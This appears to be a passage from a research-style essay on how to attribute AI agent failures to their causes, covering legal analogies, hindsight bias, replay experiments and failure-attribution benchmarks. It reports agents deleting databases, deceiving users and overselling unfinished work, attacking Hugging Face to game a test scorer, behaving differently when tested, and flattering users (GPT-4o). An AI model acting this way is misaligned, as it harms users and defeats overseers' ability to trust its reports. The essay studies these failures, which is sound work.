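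Attributions also change with scale. Suppose the chance of a deletion would have been 1 in 50,000 if every instruction had been clear. For any one lost database, the probability that the ambiguity was necessary is at least 80%. But the company would still have had a 63% chance of losing at least one database with clear instructions, and the same bounds put the probability that the ambiguity was necessary for at least one loss at only 36% to 37%. A manager explaining one deletion to a customer can reasonably blame the ambiguous instructions, but she would probably be wrong to tell her board that clear instructions would have prevented every deletion that year.

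### Past facts and future chances in court

British courts have long treated the past and the future differently. In *Mallett v McMonagle*, reported in 1970, Lord Diplock said that a court deciding what happened in the past treats anything that is more likely than not as certain. When damages depend on what will happen, or on what would have happened later without the wrong, the court estimates the chances and adjusts the damages to match. So a court will decide yes or no whether an accident injured a worker's hand, but if the hand may later develop arthritis, it will award part of the cost according to the risk.

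*Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) tested this distinction. A 13-year-old boy fractured his hip falling from a tree, the hospital missed the fracture for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the disability would have developed even with prompt treatment, and awarded 25% of the full damages, or £11,500. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed the award for the lost chance.

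On the judge's figures, out of 100 such boys, all 100 would be disabled with the delay and 75 without it, so the probability of necessity is exactly 25%. The trial judge in effect multiplied the damages by that probability. The Lords treated the issue as a question about the past, namely whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint, and concluded that they probably hadn't. If the probability had been 51%, the boy would have received full damages.

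The blood vessels are like the outdated file because the answer exists even if nobody examined the hip in time. Other cases fit Lord Diplock's rule less well. In the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man with cancer that his lump was harmless. The delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost the case because he probably would not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the law assumes everything has a determinate cause, even when medicine can't identify it. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, replied that a past event either happened or didn't, but that there is no such certainty about an event that never took place. Tweedledee and Tweedledum disagree about much the same thing in Stalnaker's second story.

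Lord Nicholls also objected that the rule produces arbitrary results. A patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can win damages, while one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing cannot. He was right about that, and a company that attributes its failures by the same rule will have the same problem. If one factor has a 45% probability of having been necessary in each of 100 separate failures, the company will never count it as a cause, although it was probably necessary in about 45 of them.

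The 42% in Gregg's case was also a forecast from the day he first saw the doctor. It doesn't directly measure how probably the delay would be responsible if he died within ten years. Out of 100 patients treated late, 75 die within that time. With prompt treatment, 58 would have. If prompt treatment never shortens a life, the delay was necessary for 17 of the 75 deaths, or 23%. The claim fails on either figure, but only the 23% takes the death into account. (Gregg was still alive when the Lords ruled, so they were partly judging something that had not yet happened.)

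Lord Hoffmann allowed that human choices may be an exception. The law treats people as having free will, which may partly explain why courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance that depended on what a third party would have done. If the database case went to court, a judge might have to decide whether an AI agent's output is more like a third party's decision or a physical condition such as a damaged hip.

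### Checking a forecast and checking an explanation

Anyone can check a series of forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. A common method, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. If the agent fails in 10% of runs, someone who always forecasts 10% will score about 0.090 over many runs. Someone who always says 3% will score about 0.095, and someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. Forecasting the true rate gives the best score in the long run.

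Attributions can't be scored this way, because they would have to be compared with the result of the imagined run, which never happened. The three investigators in the previous section who put the probability of necessity at 0.70, 0.82 and 0.97 agree on every failure rate, so they would make the same forecasts and always get the same scores.

Some attributions can still be shown to be wrong. In the 96% and 90% example, a 50% probability that ambiguity caused a particular loss of records is inconsistent with the rates. New evidence about the run can also overturn an attribution, for example if a recovered log shows that the agent had opened the outdated file. These checks can rule out attributions, but they don't confirm the ones that remain.

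Another test companies often rely on is whether the failure comes back after a repair. This is a fair test of the repair if there are enough runs. If the old failure rate was 10%, the company needs 29 runs without a failure before the chance of such a streak under an ineffective repair drops below 5%. If the old rate was 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Companies usually make repairs just after a failure, and a rare failure would probably not have recurred for a while even without the repair.

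Whether failures recur after a fix is a much weaker test of what caused the original failure than of a forecast about future ones. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete anything, the deletions will stop, whether the first was caused by the wording, the outdated file or something nobody has thought of. If the company corrects only the wording and then loses another database, the ambiguous wording may still have caused the first loss, because the agent also fails in 3% of runs with a clear instruction.

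Recurrence is better evidence about the original cause when the company changes one factor, keeps everything else the same, and measures the failure rate before and after. A fall from 10% to 3% then supports a probability of necessity of at least 70%. If removing the ambiguity doesn't lower the rate at all, then, assuming ambiguity never prevents a deletion, it wasn't necessary for any of the earlier deletions. Without that assumption, the result is only weak evidence about any single deletion.

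### Hindsight

To attribute a failure to a cause, the investigator has to use the outcome as evidence. When she learns that the database is gone, she should raise her probability from 5% to 30% that the agent opened the outdated file. But to judge whether the engineer should have foreseen the deletion, she has to ignore the outcome, which people seem to find hard.

Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, is a medical journal's reprint of the classic 1975 experiment. In one part, students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred also gave a higher probability to the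 outcome they had heard. Across four stories and 24 comparisons, hearing an outcome always raised its average probability, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but this did little to help. Their probabilities for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had heard of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence saying that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. Someone reading an agent's log after a deletion could easily give more weight to a warning that had looked routine at the time.

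Fischhoff recognised that some of this adjustment could be reasonable, because an outcome is also evidence about how likely such outcomes are. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent's deletion rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Her forecast for the next run should be 5.5%. If the agent then deletes the database, she should be 91% confident that the rate is 10%, and her estimate of how likely the deletion was should rise to 9.2%. She would be wrong to conclude that she should have said 9.2% beforehand. Fischhoff's second experiment is therefore better evidence of bias than his first, because it asked people to ignore what they had learned.

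Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on hindsight bias, covering subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnoses. However, attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a moderate effect, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they combined all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, has a similar design and a nearly identical description of its result, so the two failures may not be independent.

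It would be rash to correct an incident report by subtracting 10.8 points from every judgement of what someone should have foreseen. If a team writes down its forecasts before releasing an agent, it can consult them afterwards instead of reconstructing what it believed. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias is small. Without such a record, the team may also learn too little from its failures. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see few surprises in the past may face many in the future.

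### Failures without a count of successes

Investigators mostly study runs that failed. Even if they judge each one perfectly, those runs alone can't show whether a condition makes failure more likely. Suppose a company finds that 80% of its deletions followed ambiguous instructions. That same record could mean that ambiguous requests failed four times as often as clear ones, if 50% of all requests were ambiguous, equally often, if 80% were, or less than half as often, if 90% were.

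METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a collection of this kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. Eighteen come from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked not to be named. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and, after a quick review, chose the 18 it thought most interesting. It also warns that companies may have missed, or failed to report, much more severe incidents.

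Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach (knowingly going beyond the task's limits) and deception. The catalogue can't show how often misbehaving agents deceive people, because deception may be what made an incident interesting enough to include. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Thirteen incidents come from Anthropic's published account of its model Mythos Preview and one from its account of Opus 4.6, but the catalogue doesn't give the number of runs behind either figure. Anthropic may have tested Mythos Preview more, looked harder for problems or described them in more detail.

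*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases in which deployed systems appeared to pursue unwanted goals covertly. It draws on openly available sources, so it could include only incidents that someone had noticed and made public. The catalogue does show that such cases occur, since one well-documented incident is enough to establish that. It can also help with attribution when the record of a run is detailed enough to show how the failure came about.

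One remedy is to examine ordinary runs as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent overselling its success, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done. A developer could base a forecast on that figure, but it doesn't explain why any particular case happened.

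Investigators who can't examine thousands of runs can borrow a method from medicine, the case-control study. Dawid and his colleagues describe one on benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French doctors also prescribed for weight loss. The researchers compared 27 patients with unexplained heart valve disease with 54 people who didn't have it. Nineteen of the 27 had taken the drug, compared with three of the 54, so the odds of having taken it were about 40 times as high among the patients. Adjusting for weight, diabetes and a related drug reduced this odds ratio to about 17, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 83. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so the researchers could estimate how much the drug raised the risk without knowing how many people had taken it.

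After a few dozen deletions, a company could do the same by matching each failed run with two successful runs from the same week and comparing how often each group had an ambiguous instruction. Most companies that keep logs could probably do this in an afternoon.

### Expecting one story and finding another

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, later listed the mistaken assumptions she had started with. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but found that about 1,200 had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. She had thought reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were a garbled account of something more routine. She had also thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigators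 concluded that most of the attackers already had a way to get the answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Her expectations were closer to Dawid and Musio's backcasts, guesses about unknown past events, than to forecasts, because she formed them from public information after the attack. The records could therefore show that she was wrong about the number of agents. The claim about the scorer is harder to check because it explains why the agents acted. The messages are evidence for it, but they don't directly show whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had already known how the scorer worked.

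Cotra wrote her list after the investigation, so it depends on her memory of what she had believed. Hindsight bias normally makes people remember being less surprised than they were, which suggests that she didn't exaggerate her surprise. But people tend to write about what surprised them, and a list of errors leaves out her correct expectations.

The explanation would also have been a poor basis for a forecast. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, while about 500 given the same kind of test did not. Because the agents were influencing one another, this was closer to one event than to 1,200 for forecasting purposes, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of how often such agents attack. The incident also doesn't show how many similar tests there were in which no attack began.

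Cotra also made a forecast. She wrote in late August that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. Unlike her explanation of the attack, this forecast has a date. Scoring it will still require someone to test for the ability, because agents might have it and never use it.

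## Testing a causal claim by running the system again

An investigator can often test a suspected cause of an AI agent's failure by running the agent again with and without that factor. She restores the model, the files and the conversation as they were before the failure, then lets the agent continue from there hundreds of times under each condition. Companies already use this approach after real failures. xAI has experimented with a chatbot's prompt, and OpenAI re-tested agents after the Hugging Face attack. The conclusions a replay can support depend on which parts of the original run the investigator restores and which she leaves to chance.

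### Fresh runs from a saved state

Suppose testers in the database case restore the system to its state just before the engineer typed the instruction. They run the agent 200 times with the ambiguous wording and 200 times with the clear wording, using new random numbers for each run. The agent deletes the production database in 20 of the runs with the ambiguous wording and 6 of the runs with the clear wording.

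| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with the ambiguous instruction | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Failure rate with the clear instruction | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Difference | 7 points | 2.2 to 11.8 points |
| Excess risk ratio | 0.70 | 0.27 to 0.88 |

The testers chose the wording themselves, so hurried engineers and messy folders can't explain the difference in failure rates. The excess risk ratio is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the ambiguity was necessary for the failure. But the lower end of its interval is 0.27, so 400 runs are too few to show that the ambiguity was more likely than not a but-for cause. At the same failure rates, the testers would need about 610 runs of each wording to raise the lower end above 0.50.

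The ratio also depends on when the testers saved the state. The wording makes no difference once the agent has opened the outdated file, so replays from just after that point should give a ratio of about zero. If the agent skipped the file, replays from just after that should give a ratio of 1. The log of the real run shows which of these happened, so replaying from a later save uses more of the evidence about this particular failure.

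Replaying from a later save can also miss part of the factor's effect. If the ambiguity had made the agent more likely to open the file, a replay that starts with the file already open would not measure that. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes this problem by separating the history that the agent reads from the world that it acts on, which an investigator can restore independently. Changing the history alone measures the direct effect of what the agent was shown. If an earlier mistake had also changed the world, for instance by renaming a database, deleting the mistake from the history leaves the agent with a renamed database and no record of why, a combination that no real run would have produced. To measure the whole effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the mistake.

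### Why a successful repair needs a control

One successful run after a repair shows very little, so an engineer also needs to run the unrepaired version from the same state and compare the two.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. The failures come from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a single replacement action. The software repeats every recorded action up to that step and checks that each result matches the original exactly. The agent then continues five times from the replacement action and five times from its own original action. The diagnosis's score is the difference between the two success rates.

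As a control, Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although they had selected failures that usually recurred, so success after a restart does not by itself show that a changed action was responsible. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control (95% interval 40 to 63), but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

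In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five with the original. Two other models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised successes from none to three. Changing a single action would therefore often have rescued the run at any of at least two steps, so naming one decisive step would have meant choosing between them. Canale and Soulis say that a successful repair may coincide with the earliest cause but need not.

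Their selection rule also limits what the results show about rarer failures. They kept a failure only if the agent succeeded in at most 20% of replays from its first irreversible action. Our agent's database deletion would not qualify even if we replayed it from the moment the agent opened the outdated file, since 40% of those runs end well.

### Which step committed the agent to failure

An investigator can have the model choose an action again instead of replacing it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps everything before a chosen step the same, redraws that step from the same model, lets the run continue and records how often it still fails. Repeating this for each step shows where a second try would have helped.

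Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so a harmless step can look like a cause. Redrawing the agent's harmless opening remark would prevent most deletions, because the agent gets another chance to choose the right database later. To avoid this mistake, Shah names the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. After that step, the agent was committed to the failure. In the database case, this might be the step where the agent chose the production database, since the deletion command that followed only carried out that choice.

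When a failure requires two mistakes, each can look fully responsible, so Shah uses Shapley values to divide the effect between steps. In an artificial system where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. These checks used small invented systems in which Shah had planted the causes, so they confirm the calculation but don't show how well the method works on a real agent.

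### Whether the restored state is the original one

All of these comparisons assume that the restored copy behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed set of rules instead of a language model to choose the actions, so any divergence had to come from the restoration. They started five copies from each saved state, all with the same seed, and compared them with the uninterrupted run.

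The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not record how far the program had read through its sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted from the same wrong place in that sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, every copy matched the uninterrupted run.

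Comparing copies of a replay with each other would not have revealed this error. Neither would checking only whether the task succeeded, because the final grade was the same in every case. The unchanged grade also makes the finding less alarming. Nobody has measured whether such divergences change what a language model does. An investigator who only wants failure rates doesn't need each copy to match the original step for step, as long as both fail equally often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to state which kind of agreement their claim requires and to report how often they achieved it. None of the methods they reviewed that rerun agents from a recorded point did this.

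### Keeping the original randomness

Fresh runs show how often the agent would fail, but not what would have happened in the one run that failed if the suspected factor had been different but the chance events had been the same. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. In abduction, the investigator uses what happened to work out which background conditions were likely. In action, she changes the suspected factor. In prediction, she calculates the outcome with the changed factor and the background conditions inferred in the first step.

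For a language model, the background conditions include the random numbers that selected each token. The Gumbel-max method describes that selection with an equation. For every possible token v, take the logarithm of its probability pᵥ and add a random number gᵥ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The model outputs the token with the highest total:

token = the v that maximises log pᵥ + gᵥ.

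The Gumbel-max method adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and selects the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced the method for causal questions, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) applied it to text. If the original random numbers are lost, an algorithm in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can sample new ones that would have produced the same text. The investigator then changes the prompt, reuses the random numbers, and checks which tokens the model selects.

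Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the method with two tokens. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and selects A. If a changed prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, the method always selects A again, because A has become more likely relative to B, whereas a fresh draw would select B 30% of the time. The method's rule, called counterfactual stability, seems sensible, because it would be odd to say that the model would have switched to B after a change that made B less likely.

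The rule doesn't settle every case, though. Suppose a single token decides what the agent does with the databases. With the ambiguous instruction, the probabilities are 10% for "production", 60% for "staging" and 30% for "ask". With the clear instruction, they are 3%, 90% and 7%. The model selected "production". Another common way to draw a token is to pick a random number between 0 and 1, go down a list of tokens adding up their probabilities, and choose the token that takes the total past that number. The table compares what each method implies about the same failure.

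| How the software draws the token | Chance of "production" again with the clear instruction | Probability that the ambiguity was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same random numbers | 29% | 0.71 |
| List in the order production, staging, ask; same random number | 30% | 0.70 |
| List in the order staging, production, ask; same random number | 0% | 1 |
| Any method, new random numbers | 3% | 0.97 |

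All four produce identical failure rates, so no number of fresh runs could show which is right. The two failure rates in the earlier calculation allowed any value from 0.70 to 1, and choosing a noise model selects one by assumption. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always makes the observed token more likely in the imagined run than in a fresh draw. In the Gumbel-max row, its probability is 29% instead of 3%. An investigator who uses this method will therefore tend to find that failures would have happened anyway.

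Engineers could look up how their software draws tokens and use that method. The answer would be true of the machine, but it might depend on the order in which a developer numbered the vocabulary. The manager's sentence about the ambiguous instruction was probably not a claim about that numbering. Also, once the imagined text differs from the original by a few words, the remaining random numbers are applied to different sentences, so "the same luck" no longer has a clear meaning. For most incident reports, fresh runs reported with a range that reflects the uncertainty seem preferable to a single figure from a noise model.

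### Making inference repeatable

Recording the seed would remove the need to guess the random numbers, but the same prompt and seed can still give different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which token is chosen when the choice between two tokens is close. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

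In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published replacement routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of the model Qwen3-8B with these routines produced identical output. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer the same approach.

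In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed repeatable output forced a whole batch onto the slower routines and cut its speed by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the fast routines, then checking it and redoing any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) changes how the server schedules requests, since most of the fast routines give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) adds that making the arithmetic repeatable is not enough if the server's scheduler or memory gives the model something different the second time.

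Early in 2026, *LLM-42* suggested that companies mostly used repeatable inference for debugging rather than for serving customers. If so, most failures in real use happen on servers that can't reproduce them exactly. An investigator can still feed the recorded text back to the model up to any point, which restores what the agent had read and written, but she can't recover what the original server would have produced next.

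### Tracing a failure to training

A claim such as "training rewarded finished tasks, so the agent didn't stop to ask" puts the cause months before the run. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and they can run each one on the same task. If the checkpoint from before a certain stage of training deletes the database in 3% of runs and the checkpoint from after it does so in 10%, something in that stage probably raised the rate. But the stage may have included thousands of examples and several kinds of reward, so the comparison can only narrow down the cause.

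A related test in Shah's method is to restore the run at some step and let a different model continue. Suppose an earlier checkpoint takes over after the agent has read the outdated file. If the earlier checkpoint asks the engineer for confirmation, that points to the later training as a cause. If it also deletes the database, the file may be unclear enough to mislead either checkpoint.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples. This is expensive, and one retrained model is not enough, because training also involves chance. Two retrainings on the same data might produce models with deletion rates of 4% and 8%. Running one of those models 10,000 times would measure its own rate precisely, but not how much the rate varies between retrainings. The developer also needs a control, such as models trained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

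Influence functions estimate the result of removing an example without any retraining. Let θ be the model's internal numbers, L(z) the error on a training example z, and f the probability of the behaviour in question. If there are n examples, removing z changes f by about

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as θ changes, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained model. An example gets a large score if unlearning it would push θ in a direction that affects the behaviour. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the error and that removing one example moves θ only slightly. Large models don't clearly meet the first condition, and H is so big that researchers have to approximate it.

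Better approximations wouldn't solve the problem of redundant examples. If 500 examples each taught the agent to finish without asking, removing one would leave 499 that teach the same lesson. Each example's influence might then be close to zero even though together they explain the behaviour, much as neither the monitor's fault nor the switch's counted as a cause under the but-for test. So the developer should treat a ranking as a list of possible causes, and test them by removing the top 500 together and retraining.

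Even a successful retraining would support only a general claim. To conclude that the reward caused this particular deletion, one has to calculate the excess risk ratio again, using the retrained model as the comparison instead of the clear instruction.

### How well automated methods find the responsible step

Replay takes time, so many developers would rather have a language model read the log and identify what caused the failure. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. Human labellers marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Shah gives about 14% as the best accuracy for identifying the step, while Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

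Attribution was difficult partly because the *Who&When* logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the *Who&When* cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete logs and runnable systems. With the complete logs, the best method identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Letting it rerun the system to test its answers raised accuracy for steps to 33.3% and hardly changed accuracy for agents.

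The decisive mistake is harder to find in longer runs. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 1,140 failed runs in which a median of 48 steps followed that mistake. The best existing method tested found the exact step in 13.2% of cases, while the paper's own method found it in 24.1% and the responsible role in 51.1%. Other methods use a model's internal signals instead of its written answer. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on the signals inside a language model as it reads a log, and improved on the best competing method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of *Who&When*.

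These scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels have problems of their own. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule which always names the last step, without reading anything, matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time in the sets of failures they examined. They then used replay to look for steps that had made success impossible. Only 66 of their 596 failures had one. In the rest, the agent had stopped while it could still have finished the job, and the label marked the point where it gave up. (The shortcut wouldn't work on Zhang and colleagues' runs, where the labelled mistake usually comes long before the end.)

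*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem in *Who&When*. In 26 of the 58 runs by one of its systems, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the scaffold had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labellers mostly named some other agent as responsible. An agent may well have made a mistake earlier in those runs, but correcting it would not have saved them, because the filter would still have stopped them. A simple text search found these crashes. The rest of the study is less certain because a language model did the annotation. The model's annotations placed the origin of the failure before the labelled step in 37 of 88 runs.

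Some disagreement is unavoidable, because researchers define the decisive step differently. Jin and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Shah looks for the latest step at which a second try would still have helped. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it lets it through, they assign the failure to the checker. Researchers using these definitions could choose three different steps in the same log without anyone having made an error. Chen and colleagues' labellers at first agreed only moderately well on the step, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a failure as having several defensible attributions.

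It is therefore better to use failures whose cause is already known. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then plants an error, which gives 12,326 failures with known origins. *AgenTracer* uses planted errors and replay to produce training data for a small model that identifies the source of a failure. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

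Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run, so they don't need labels. GPT-6 Astra came eighth by this measure, but first when they scored the same answers by agreement with the step that the other models chose most often. A model that could repair a failure afterwards could not necessarily prevent it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it was told that a run had failed, but by 30.6 when it watched the same runs as they happened and could step in once.

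For a single incident, an automated attribution is best used as a hypothesis to test. *DoVer* (2025) does this by proposing an explanation, changing the suspected message or plan at a saved point, and resuming the run. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that a judge able to run code and tests agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.833 against 0.929). Weaker judges tended to blame a defective task when the agent was at fault, an error that favors the agent's seller.

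### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though that reasoning may not reliably explain the action. In the database case, the agent might write, "The file lists this database as a test copy, so I can delete it." That sentence could be one of the causes of the deletion, because it comes first and is part of the model's input for each token that follows. An explanation written after an action could not have caused it and is at best evidence about what came earlier. In the PocketOS case, for example, the data was already gone when the agent admitted to violating its guardrails.

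An investigator can test the reasoning an agent wrote before the deletion like any other factor. She restores the run, removes the sentence about the file, and reruns the agent from that point many times. If the deletion rate falls from 60% to 10%, the sentence helped cause the deletion. If the rate stays at 60%, either the file influenced the agent even without that sentence, or the agent wrote the sentence again. She can tell which by reading the new runs.

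The investigator has to edit the transcript carefully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. So a replay that moves a sentence from the agent's reasoning to elsewhere in the conversation changes both the sentence's position and its apparent source.

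An agent's reasoning can also omit a factor that mattered, and replay can put a minimum on how often this happens. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 120 of 200 runs when it has read the outdated file, and in 15 of 200 when it hasn't. At least 105 of the 120 deletions would not have happened without the file. If the file appears in the agent's reasoning in only 30 of the 120, then it was necessary but unmentioned in at least 75. An investigator who ruled out the file because the reasoning didn't mention it would usually have been wrong. This count has to be made separately for each model and kind of task, because a model's reasoning may reliably include one influence but omit another.

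The reason an agent gives for its action is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for ruling out a suspected cause. It deserves more weight when it includes a detail the agent could only have got from the suspected source, such as a misspelt database name that appears only in the outdated file.

### Where replay fails

Replay requires the model that failed. If a company has withdrawn it, outsiders who used it only over the internet have only the log. Running the successor model on the same task shows whether the successor would fail, which may matter more to customers but doesn't explain the old failure. Exact replay may be impossible even for a current model if someone else hosts it, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with the one hosted service they tried.

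The surroundings also change, as websites get new content, passwords expire, and other people edit the files. Some actions can't be repeated safely. Wang and colleagues warn that current tools for restoring agents can send the same payment twice. Investigators therefore substitute imitation services, as Shah does, but the agent may not treat them like the real ones. Saving a consistent state takes work when many parts of a system act at the same time, and *DoVer* reports that adding this ability to two existing systems needed considerable engineering.

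Imitations create a further problem if the model can recognise them. It might realise it is in a test if the customer database has no customers, or if the payment service always responds instantly. An agent that is more careful when it appears to be in a test might delete the database in 2 of 200 replays with the ambiguous instruction and 1 of 200 with the clear one. The investigator might then conclude that the wording hardly mattered, even though the replays had not recreated the conditions of the failure. She could check whether her unchanged replays fail about as often as the agent does in ordinary use, but after a single incident she usually doesn't know that rate.

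Rare failures take many replays to study, even in a perfect copy. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs, 200 replays have a 98% chance of including no deletions, and it would take an average of 200,000 replays to get the 20 deletions in the example at the start of this section. Starting from a later point, where the agent is already close to the mistake, makes failures more common and reduces the number of replays needed, but it can't show what brought the agent to that point.

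Agents that influence one another are the hardest case. To replay the attack on Hugging Face, investigators would have to restore about 1,200 agents, their shared messages and the order in which those messages arrived. A slight delay might lead one agent to read a different message first, and the change could spread to hundreds of others. Each replay of the whole group would count as only one observation, so 200 replays in each of two arms would require 480,000 agent runs. An agent could have been important even if the attack still went ahead without it, because another agent might have posted the same idea a minute later.

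## How AI companies have explained their own failures

The company that built a failed system can usually replay the failure more easily than anyone else, because it has the model, the logs and the computers. It also has a lot to lose if the cause is embarrassing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published accounts of their own failures since April 2025. In these accounts, the companies name causes but don't give the probability that any named cause was responsible.

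### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed only its excessive focus on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

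OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

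There is only weak evidence that each change was harmless on its own. OpenAI tests such changes separately before combining them, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, so a change that made the model a little more flattering could have passed. It might even have scored well, since the users who tried the combined update seemed to like it.

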